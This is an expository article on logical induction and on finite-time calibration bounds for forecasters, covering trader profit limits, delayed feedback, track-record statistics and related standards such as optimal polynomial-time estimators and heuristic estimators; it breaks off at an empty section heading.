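A logical inductor over PA is biased forever on some sequences of independent sentences, at least when judged by ordinary arithmetical truth. For example, let φ_1 be "PA is consistent", φ_2 be "PA together with φ_1 is consistent", φ_3 be "PA together with φ_2 is consistent", and so on. A fast program can write these sentences down if it abbreviates them suitably.

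1. If everything PA proves is true, then φ_1 is true. Adding a true sentence to PA cannot create a contradiction, so φ_2 is true as well, and so are all the others.
2. Each sentence in the list provably implies φ_1. By coherence, none of their limiting prices can be higher than that of φ_1. Suppose that φ_1 settles at 70%.
3. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n cannot keep exceeding a ceiling that the limiting prices respect. From some day on, the market therefore prices φ_n below 71% on day n.

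Every sentence is true, yet the market eventually assigns each new one a probability below 71%. The average error therefore cannot keep returning to zero, which Recurring Unbiasedness would require if the sentences were decidable. A trader who buys a share every day at 70 cents does not exploit the market, because worlds in which PA is inconsistent remain plausible and the trader's losses in those worlds grow without limit.

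Whether the 70% is a mistake depends on what the probability is about. If it is about the ordinary whole numbers, it is 30 points too low, provided that PA proves only truths. The sentence means that a particular search will never find a contradiction, which seems as definite as any claim about a computer program. But if P_∞ only distributes weight over the completions of PA, the 70% can't be wrong, because PA's axioms do not favor the completions that contain the sentence over the others.

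The first view is more convincing for arithmetic, particularly for Π1 sentences. Someone who trusts PA and learns that a Π1 sentence is independent of it can conclude that the sentence is true. A logical inductor over PA cannot get this information from PA's theorems, because PA never proves that a sentence is independent of it. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in PA that PA fails to prove some sentence would also prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so a logical inductor over ZFC gives PA's consistency a limiting price of 1. But ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so the same problem arises for sentences independent of ZFC.

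The second view is easier to defend in set theory. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Gödel thought it was still definitely true or false. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins has argued that there are many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. If Hamkins is right, there is no outcome that could show a price of 50% to be too high or too low.

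One can also treat the limiting price as a prior probability, to be updated on evidence from outside Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b_1, b_2, … that Γ does not mention, which could stand for the bits of a webcam image. Sentences about these symbols are independent of Γ, but someone can check them by looking at the image. They also prove that P_∞ gives every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the string gets in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. A limiting price for a sentence about the image can turn out to be a good or bad forecast because the camera supplies the outcome, but nothing comparable supplies one for the consistency of PA.

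### Any prices at all for the first N days

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is (Closure under Finite Perturbations). Garrabrant and colleagues give the example that a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to 0 on day 23. The same holds for changes to the first N days, however large N is.

The proof shows how to turn any trader that exploits the original market into one that exploits the altered market. The original trader may keep using early prices long afterwards, for example by buying as many shares each day as the price of φ on day 1. The new trader's program therefore stores the original early prices as constants and uses them wherever the old formulas refer to those days. After the last altered day, the two traders make identical trades at identical prices. The early trades change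 the new trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so its gains are still unbounded and its losses are still bounded.

Therefore, no result that follows from the criterion alone can guarantee a good price on a given date. This includes provability induction, the unbiasedness theorems and the theorem about pseudorandom sequences, since they all hold for every logical inductor. For the same reason, a logical inductor may give an unproven sentence a probability of exactly 1 on some days. This violates Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which reserves probabilities 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true.

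A day's number is also a poor guide to how much a logical inductor has learned. The forum post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers a logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on, where the nth day in the list is 2^(2^n). These prices form a logical inductor that is safe even from traders whose running time grows exponentially in n, because by day 2^(2^n) a trader who may use time polynomial in the day number has enough time to imitate an exponential-time trader on its nth day. The same market thus meets a much stricter standard if its prices are read only on the listed days, which means waiting from day 65,536 to about day 4.3 billion for the next forecast.

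Two logical inductors over the same theory can also keep assigning different prices to the same sentences on the same days. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs such a pair. The traders in one market don't have enough time to check the sentences in its example, but the other market admits slower traders that can. Suppose the first market prices each sentence φ_n near 50 cents on day n, while the second already prices the true ones near $1 and the false ones near 0. Both markets satisfy the criterion, but their average does not. It prices true sentences near 75 cents and false ones near 25, so a fast trader can tell from the price which sentences to buy and which to sell. The criterion therefore does not determine a unique price for φ_n on day n, even for large n.

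### No computable deadline for all theorems

The price of every theorem tends to 1, so for each theorem φ and each margin ε there is a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. One might hope for a program that calculates such a day, or at least a later one, from φ and ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor has a program of this kind that works for all theorems, provided that Γ can represent computable functions, as PA can. Suppose that a computable function f(φ, ε) gave a safe day for every theorem. Take any sentence φ and run two searches at the same time:

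1. Search for a proof of φ in Γ.
2. Search for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and the second cannot succeed, because f gives a day after which the price stays above 1 − 1/b. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the price settles below 1 by Non-Dogmatism. For a large enough b, it therefore eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. Running both searches would thus determine, for every sentence, whether Γ proves it. No program can do that for a theory like PA, so f cannot be computable.

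The argument uses few facts about traders. It rules out a deadline for any computable probabilities that tend to 1 on theorems and settle below 1 on everything else. The second condition is needed because a reasoner that gives every sentence 100% from the first day has a perfect deadline for theorems, but is equally sure of every false sentence.

The result does not rule out deadlines for restricted classes of sentences. For any finite list of theorems, a single day is late enough for all of them, although nobody may know which day it is. The argument also does not apply to sentences of the form "this program prints 1 within n steps". A computer can check these by running the program, so a computable deadline for them would not lead to a contradiction, though this does not prove that a particular logical inductor has one. The result does not rule out bounds on average error either, since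 it concerns the last day on which the price of one theorem is too low.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge. They left measuring this trade-off as an open problem.

### What the algorithm guarantees on every day

The prices set by Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limit each trader's profits to a definite amount from the first day, which the criterion does not require. The bound comes from the proof that no efficient trader exploits these prices. TradingFirm's gain is always less than $1, and apart from its copy of the kth trader with budget b, the rest of it can lose at most $2 in total, so that copy's gain is always less than $3. TradingFirm scales the copy down by a factor of 2^(k+b), so before scaling, its net worth is less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.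 The same bound applies to the original trader if it starts on day k or later and never risks as much as b dollars.

For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the bound is 3 × 2^21, or about $6.3 million. If that trader gains 10 cents on each share, it can buy nearly 63 million shares before the algorithm has to remove the advantage. A budget of $10 raises the limit to about $3.2 billion. A share is worth at most $1, so a trader who buys one share of an underpriced theorem gains far less than the limit. The bound therefore allows almost any price for that theorem before its proof appears.

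Most traders would also be further down the list than place 20. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, so if the list is ordered by length, a trader with a program that long might be around place one million. Its bound would then have about 301,000 digits. However, the list can be in any order that a program can produce, so someone worried about a particular bias could put the trader that looks for it first. With a budget of $1, that trader's bound is $12, or 120 shares at 10 cents each. But moving one trader to the front pushes others down the list.

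The rapid growth with k comes from the chosen weights. The proof would also work if TradingFirm replaced the factor 2^−k with 1/(k(k + 1)), because these fractions also add up to 1. The 20th trader's limit would then be $2,520, and the millionth trader's would be about $6 trillion.

A trader that reinvests, like the one in the proof of Unbiasedness From Feedback, can reach its limit much sooner. Suppose it bets on one sentence at a time, buying 0.05 shares for every dollar it has and waiting until Γ decides the sentence before betting again. A budget of $1 is enough. If the sentences were underpriced by 10 cents on average, the natural logarithm of its wealth after m settled bets would be at least 0.0025m. At place 20 under the original weights, the logarithm must stay below about 15.7, so the average underpricing must be less than 10 cents after about 6,300 settled bets. Even at place one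 million, about 277 million settled bets would be enough to guarantee this.

This is a finite-time bound on bias, but time is measured in settled bets rather than days. It also applies only to the sentences this trader buys, as a group, so it gives no guarantee about the next sentence alone.

### Why slow answers delay correction

A trader's net worth has to stay above −b in every plausible world. While a sentence is undecided, it may be false in some plausible world, where its shares would be worthless. The trader therefore has to count their full cost as a possible loss and cannot use that part of its budget for another bet. It could sell the shares back, but at an unchanged price it would only recover what it paid. Spreading the money over many sentences reduces the risk of bad luck, but all of them may be false in the same plausible world, so their total cost must still fit within the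 budget.

The delay therefore depends on how long the answers take to arrive. Suppose the reinvesting trader needs 6,300 settled bets. If each answer arrives 100 days after the bet, settling them all takes 630,000 days. If the answer to a bet made on day n arrives on day 2n, each bet doubles the day number, and the last answer arrives on a day whose number has about 1,900 digits. The mispricing and the profit on each bet would be the same in both cases.

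The algorithm can prevent simple contradictions between prices from the first day. If φ and "not φ" together cost less than $1, a trader who buys both profits immediately in every plausible world, so it can trade any amount without risking a loss. Suppose the first trader on the list buys 1,000 shares of each for every dollar by which their combined price falls short of $1. A shortfall of 30 cents would earn it $90 in one day, above its $12 limit, so the algorithm cannot allow that shortfall even once. However, the algorithm cannot rule out errors this early in a pair of prices like 70 and 30 cents, which add up to $1 but may both be wrong.

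## Calibration bounds that hold after finitely many forecasts

Weather forecasters find out each day whether the previous day's forecast came true. For forecasters who get this kind of regular feedback, some bounds on calibration error hold after a stated number of forecasts. The logical induction criterion alone does not provide such bounds.

This research grew out of a limit theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The theorem concerns a forecaster who starts with one coherent distribution over everything that might happen and forecasts rain each day by conditioning on what has happened so far. Suppose someone checks the forecasts on a set of days, deciding each evening, from what is known by then, whether to include the next day. If the set is infinite, the forecaster's own distribution gives probability 1 that the difference between the average forecast and the frequency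 of rain on those days tends to zero.

Dawid found it disturbing that coherence makes forecasters certain of their own long-run calibration, although no realistic forecaster would be. Suppose each day the forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. According to the forecaster's distribution, these events are independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 800 of the first 1,000 days, that distribution gave such a record a probability below 10^−80. Yet it still gives 50% for the next day, because that probability is already conditioned on all the earlier days. A forecaster who reacts to the record by changing the 50% to 80% is incoherent.

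The certainty would be justified if some coherent forecaster were calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid thought this doubtful but not impossible, and Oakes (1985) proved it impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance can prevent calibration. When the forecast x is at most 50%, the opponent sets the chance of rain to x + 50%, and when x is higher, to 100% − x. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value used infinitely often.

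Gödel's construction gives arithmetic sentences that are true exactly when a given program assigns them a probability below 50%. Real weather does not depend on forecasts in this way.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, showed that each forecasting system fails to be calibrated on most sequences, where "most" is defined topologically, without probabilities. Roughly, any finite record, however well calibrated, could continue with a stretch that ruins its calibration, and on typical sequences this happens repeatedly. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot made the related argument that theorems on which Bayesians are certain to converge to the truth make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

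*Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies that the complaint fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the axiom that lets one add the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues object to the topological standard itself, because meeting it would require extreme prior opinions about how frequencies behave in the limit. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problems and atypical for others. These replies defend the rationality of a coherent forecaster, but they give an outsider no reason to share the forecaster's confidence, because the probability of 1 comes from the distribution whose accuracy is in doubt.

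### Calibration against any sequence

Oakes's opponent must know the forecast before choosing the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster choose the forecast partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not today's random draw. For example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45% and 55%, the opponent can no longer make every 45% day rainy and every 55% day dry. Foster and Vohra proved that some method of this kind is calibrated in the long run whatever the weather. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the result without review because it "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first technical report.

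Hart's own proof, from 1995, also bounds the average gap between forecast and frequency after finitely many days. The gap for each forecast value is the difference between that value and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it, and the average weights each value by its number of days.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. Each day the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain and announce the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average gap.
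2. Luck adds to the gap as well. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically misses its expected value by up to about √n/2. Over N values and T days, this adds at most √(N/T)/2 to the expected average gap, which is no more than 1/(2N) once T reaches N³.
3. So for every strategy of the opponent there is a reply with an expected average gap of at most 1/N. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single randomised strategy that does as well against every opponent. It applies because both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise.

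A thousand forecasts are therefore enough to keep the expected gap to at most 10 percentage points, and a million are enough to keep it to at most 1 point. The proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it, though other proofs do construct one.

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can meet the bound, so meeting it is no sign of insight. Because the bound is an average over all forecasts, it can also hide serious errors at probabilities the forecaster seldom uses. After a million forecasts, an average gap of 1 point is consistent with 10,000 forecasts of 99.5% that all turn out wrong. The bound is therefore of little use to someone who cares mainly about claims made with near certainty.

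### How fast the error can shrink

Later work usually states the total error, which is the average gap multiplied by the number of forecasts T. If the forecaster used the value p on n(p) days and it rained on m(p) of them, the total is the sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all values of p. Hart's bound on this total is about T^(2/3). The rate comes from a trade-off in the proof, where a finer grid of values reduces rounding errors but leaves fewer days per value to average out luck.

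Nobody improved on the T^(2/3) bound for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. The paper's forecaster uses new forecasts to cancel old errors. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. On a day when the chance of rain is 55%, the forecaster can still announce 60%. Rain is then less likely than forecast, so on average this reduces the surplus of rainy days.

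Dagan and colleagues study this through a game on a row of cells, each representing a forecast value. One player points to an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means it has rained more often than forecast at that value, and a minus means it has rained less often. Before placing the sign, the second player may erase any pluses to the right of the cell and any minuses to its left, because forecasts for the new day could reduce those errors. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

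Dai and Fishelson (2026) used a better strategy for this game in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* to obtain the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a fast algorithm that also improves on T^(2/3), but does not give the exponent.

In the other direction, Dagan and colleagues proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than T^0.54389. Their opponent fixes all the outcomes before seeing any forecasts, so the limit holds even when outcomes cannot react to the forecasts. For a million forecasts, the two exponents give total errors of about 1,800 and 9,500, or average gaps of about 0.2 and 0.95 percentage points. These figures ignore constant factors, which could change them considerably.

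The usual measure of calibration error is sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. If it rains on exactly half of T days, a forecast of 50% every day has no error. But if the forecaster says 50.001% one day, 50.002% the next and so on, each value occurs only once and the total error is about T/2. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. The gradual weights in Garrabrant and colleagues' Recurring Calibration theorem have a similar effect.

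The upper and lower bounds for smooth calibration now both grow like √T and differ only by a constant factor. Earlier work had shown that tossing a fair coin for each outcome isn't enough to force an error of this size, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by adjusting the forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu, who developed the proof partly with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, use an opponent that makes such corrections harder. The more often it has rained compared with the forecasts so far, the higher this opponent sets the chance of rain. If the accumulated difference reaches √T/3, the opponent repeats the same weather until the end, so the difference can't shrink. Against this opponent, every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155.

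Ji and Gu also describe a 2025 algorithm by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that uses no randomness. After T forecasts on any sequence, changing its forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 forecasts, that is an average change of at most about 2 percentage points. This guarantee is compatible with Oakes's theorem. An opponent might make it rain on every day with a 49.9% forecast and on no day with a 50.1% forecast, but if there are equally many of each, changing them all to 50% makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

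### When the answers arrive late

All these bounds assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid contrasts this with a forecaster who, on 31 December, writes down a probability of rain for every day of the coming year and never revises them. A mathematician who assigns probabilities to a list of open problems is closer to the second forecaster. Some answers may come within a week, but the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, had no proof until Alpöge released one in November 2026.

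If every answer is known to arrive within n rounds, one can run n copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has the answer to its previous forecast before it makes the next. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes this approach for conformal prediction, a family of methods that give a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated frequency. Each copy handles only T/n of the T rounds, so a total error that would grow like T^(2/3) becomes n × (T/n)^(2/3), which is larger by a factor of n^(1/3). A delay of up to 1,000 rounds thus multiplies the bound by ten. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also obtains a finite-time bound that depends explicitly on the delay, assuming the delay is fixed.

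Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, allow varying delays that the forecaster doesn't know in advance. Their example is a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and learns the answer only at a follow-up visit. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be unbiased under a whole class of tests, such as separate checks on different groups of patients. For tests built from a fixed list of features, Farina and Perdomo bound the total error by a constant times √(T + D), where D is the sum of the delays.

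Suppose the constant is 1 and there are 10,000 forecasts. If each answer arrives one round later, the bound is about 141, or 1.4 percentage points per forecast. With an average delay of 100 rounds, it is about 1,005, or 10 points per forecast. If the answer to the nth forecast arrives in round 2n, D is about T²/2 and the bound is about 71 points per forecast, which is too large to be useful. Making more forecasts does not help in this case, because the bound grows in proportion to T. The average error is guaranteed to approach zero only if D grows more slowly than T².

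There is no such assurance about delays in mathematics. No program can calculate, from a sentence's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof in PA, if it has one. If one could, a second program could determine whether any sentence is a theorem of PA by checking every proof up to that limit, but no program can determine this for every sentence.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore allow the delays to grow without limit. Their algorithm, EvOp, chooses among a list of forecasters by comparing them in pairs. It scores a pair only on forecasts where the two differ noticeably, and it starts each new test only after learning the result of the previous one. The theorem on Unbiasedness From Feedback relies on the same kind of waiting. EvOp then copies the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best, with a small handicap for forecasters further down the list. If a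 forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities on some infinite series of events, and the outcomes of all those events are eventually revealed, EvOp's forecasts for that series converge to the same probabilities. This convergence result gives no guarantee when the best available forecaster is good but doesn't give the true probabilities.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor bound how long this takes for a finite list of forecasters that keep disagreeing, though they write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." The bound is the day reached after a number of steps proportional to log(1/p), where p is the accepted chance of failure. The first step starts with a forecast on day 1. Each step runs to the day the forecast's answer arrives, then to the next day on which the forecasters disagree. If the answer to a forecast made on day n arrives on day 10^n, three steps lead to day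 10^(10^10), even if the forecasters disagree every day. If some answers never arrive, as with a program that runs forever, the bound is infinite.

Even moderate delays can distort a record if they depend on the answers. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds when answers arrive late, provided the delays do not depend on the answers. Mathematical claims can easily violate this condition, as when a search finds counterexamples to false claims long before anyone proves the true ones.

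### How much a clean record supports

Calibration at 99% can also be assessed without a forecasting algorithm, by counting how many claims stated at 99% were false. Suppose someone made N such claims and all were true. If the person's real error rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^N. The 95% upper limit on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

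A record of 30 claims, all true, supports an error rate of at most about 10%, and a record of 100 supports about 3%. It takes about 300 to support the 1% that the forecaster stated, and about 3,000 to support a claimed certainty of 99.9%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose error rate is exactly 1%, has only a 4.9% chance of getting 300 claims right in a row, and so will usually fail this test. If one claim in the record is false, it takes about 470 to bring the limit down to 1%.

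Independence here means that, for a forecaster with a given error rate, one error does not make another more likely. The claims may still be linked through the person who makes them. Dawid discusses an earlier argument by Harrison about someone who estimates unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and then learns that 80% of a very large number of the true values lie above the stated medians. Harrison concluded that the quantities are related because the same person assessed them. This kind of link makes a track record informative about the next claim, and the 3/N rule allows for it by treating the error rate as unknown but the same for all the claims.

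Errors that come in groups weaken the bound more. Suppose the 300 claims come from 30 papers, ten from each, and the claims in each paper are either all true or all false, depending on one lemma. The record then contains only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

For weaker links, statisticians replace N with an effective number,

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

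where m is the number of claims in each group and ρ is the correlation between two claims in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims count as about 158, which gives a limit of 1.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 55, and the limit is 5.5%. The formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, and for a record without errors it is somewhat cautious when the error rate is small. Taken at face value, it means that a forecaster whose claims come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 would need 1,650 of them, all true, to support an error rate of 1%.

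## Other formal standards for estimates under limited computation

The logical induction criterion applies to a market that runs forever, and the finite bounds for forecasters apply to long records. Researchers have proposed other standards for reasoners who lack the time to work out an answer. These standards concern an agent's decisions, its average accuracy over a collection of questions, or the way its estimates respond to arguments. Some constrain estimates at a finite stage, and others only in the limit. Most apply to many sentences at once and do not constrain the estimate for any single sentence.

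### Decisions instead of prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes the standard closest to logical induction. In each round an agent chooses an option, states the reward it expects, and then receives a reward. Hypotheses take the place of traders. Each is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward for it. Roughly, the agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that promise high rewards and whose recommendations yield them.

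Suppose that each round the agent chooses between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents will fail its tests, because the tickets pay about 10 cents on average. If a fast rule could pick out rounds in which half the tickets pay, a hypothesis that made the same promise only in those rounds would pass its tests, and the agent would have to start buying tickets in those rounds.

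Oesterheld and colleagues designed the theory partly for games between agents that predict each other. In these games, assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions because an agent's environment contains descriptions of the agent itself. They prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies such agents can settle on.

The standard sets no deadline, so an agent can choose badly for a million rounds and still satisfy it, and the tests can become rarer over time. The standard also doesn't cover a decision that comes up only once. And because the agent learns from rewards, it would learn nothing from a ticket on a sentence that nobody ever decides.

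### The best efficient estimate on average

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet about a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Nobody present can factor it, but it is clearly not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The usual estimate of 1/ln N gives a 6.3% chance that it is prime, and excluding the three divisors multiplies this by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which raises it to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) Betting on prime breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, so the bet is worth taking. In this case it loses, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

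Kosoy's standard treats such a number as one draw from a distribution of questions. For each size k there is a probability distribution over yes-or-no questions x. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and gives each question a number. In the basic version, P is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator Q satisfies

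E[(P(x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − t(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. The function ε may depend on Q.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Kosoy proves that they are calibrated in the limit, provided that questions with estimates in the range being checked do not become too rare. The estimate that either of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their separate estimates, and the estimate that two suitably independent claims are both true is the product. If there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then a constant estimate of 50% is optimal for some yes-or-no questions about their inputs.

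The inequality allows any errors for the first million values of k, so it does not constrain the estimates at any finite stage. It also does not constrain the estimate for any individual question, because an error on one question counts only in proportion to that question's probability.

It even breaks down when there is just one question of each size. Take the sentences "the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is a 7":

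1. A program that always answers 100% has zero error whenever the sentence is true.
2. A program that always answers 0% has zero error whenever the sentence is false.
3. An optimal P must do nearly as well as both programs at every k, so its own error must tend to zero. It would have to predict the digits.

If no fast program can predict the digits, a sequence of sentences of the form "the nth digit is 7" has no optimal estimator. Kosoy uses a closely related argument to show that some problems have none. A logical inductor can still settle on a probability of 10% if the digits are pseudorandom. A trader who always bets on 7 wins on only a tenth of the days, which is not enough to exploit the market.

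Optimal estimators exist, for a somewhat weaker choice of ε, when a program can generate random questions along with their answers. Kosoy's construction lists every program of up to l bits, runs each one for a limited time on l⁴ solved examples, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. For l = 20, there are about 2.1 million programs and 160,000 examples. If all estimates lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% chance that the chosen program's mean squared error is within about 0.015 of the best on the list. For comparison, always answering 50% has a mean squared error of 0.25.

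So this algorithm has a finite-time bound even though the definition of optimality does not. But programs of 20 bits can do very little, and a list of all programs of up to 1,000 bits would have about 10^301 entries.

Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime has a known deadline, because we know how long it takes to test the number. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors) has no deadline, and a bet on the continuum hypothesis cannot be settled from ZFC.

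### Tests that need a stated number of examples

Learning theory, the mathematics of how programs generalise from examples, offers standards that take effect after a stated number of examples. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines one of them using distinguishers. A distinguisher is a program that receives a random question with either its true answer or a made-up one, chosen with the probability that the predictor gave, and accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor meets the standard if, for every distinguisher in a stated class, the chance of acceptance differs by at most ε between true and made-up answers.

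For example, suppose a predictor gives 50% to "n is prime" for every large n. A distinguisher accepts when n ends in 5 and the attached answer is "prime". It never accepts a true answer, but it accepts 5% of the answers sampled from the predictor, since a tenth of the numbers end in 5 and half of those get the answer "prime". The predictor therefore fails for any ε below 0.05.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes how this standard depends on whether the distinguisher receives the predicted probability. If it does not, the standard corresponds closely to multiaccuracy, which requires an average error near zero on each group of questions in a stated class. If it does, the standard corresponds to multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group. According to *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*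 (2022), these ideas came from research on algorithmic fairness, where the groups are parts of a population.

Recurring Unbiasedness is a limiting relative of multicalibration, because its weightings can use the market's prices. It covers every efficient weighting with infinite total weight, whereas the standards from learning theory cover only a stated class of tests. The smaller class makes finite bounds possible. Suppose someone wants to check a fixed predictor with M tests, each of which gives every question a weight from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality,

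2 ln(2M/δ) / ε²

randomly drawn questions with known answers are enough to measure the average weighted error on every test to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand tests, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 8,500 questions. A million tests would need only about 14,000.

However, each of these errors is an average over the whole distribution, so small groups of questions barely affect it. Being completely wrong about 1% of the questions adds only 1 percentage point to a predictor's error. One sentence among 10,000 that are equally likely to be drawn can add at most 0.01 percentage points, so the bound doesn't constrain its probability. The questions also have to be a random sample. In mathematics, the questions with known answers are often the easier ones, and accuracy on them may not carry over to open problems.

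### Estimates that respond to arguments

A standard that applies to one sentence at a time cannot be based on average accuracy. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from arguments instead. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess based on those arguments. A later argument may change the guess.

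The main ingredient is the presumption of independence, which estimates the probability of "A and B" as P(A) × P(B) when nothing is known about how A and B are related. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, with a probability of about 1/ln N each, gives about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit, which supports the twin prime conjecture. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence would also give infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until the estimate is corrected for the fact that one number in each pair is even.

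Fermat's last theorem for fourth powers makes a good worked case. It states that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Let a be at least as large as b, and start with a = 6:

1. If there is a solution, c⁴ lies above 6⁴ = 1,296 and is at most 2,592. There are 1,296 whole numbers in this range.
2. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴. One of them, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power.
3. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of solutions is 6 × 1/1,296, or about 0.0046.
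4. Repeating this for every a and adding the results gives about 0.028 expected solutions. The chance that there is at least one is therefore about 2.8%.

Christiano and colleagues then revise this figure argument by argument. Because 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 is not a fourth power, a = 6 gives no solution, and the estimate falls to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so only solutions without a common factor need counting, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Numbers of both forms are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. For large a, the expected number of solutions is about 0.19/a². Checking every a up to 2,000 without finding a solution would therefore leave a roughly 0.01% chance that one exists, and Fermat proved that none does.

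The same method fails badly for cubes. The expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the method initially gives a 100% chance that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions up to a million, but a search finds none. That alone could be chance, with a probability of about 5%. But a formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and mathematicians have shown that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 100% to 0%.

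The 100% accounted only for uncertainty due to chance, not for the possibility that someone would find a reason for the events to be related. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates need not be calibrated.

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988 by finding a solution. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

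### What a heuristic estimator would have to satisfy

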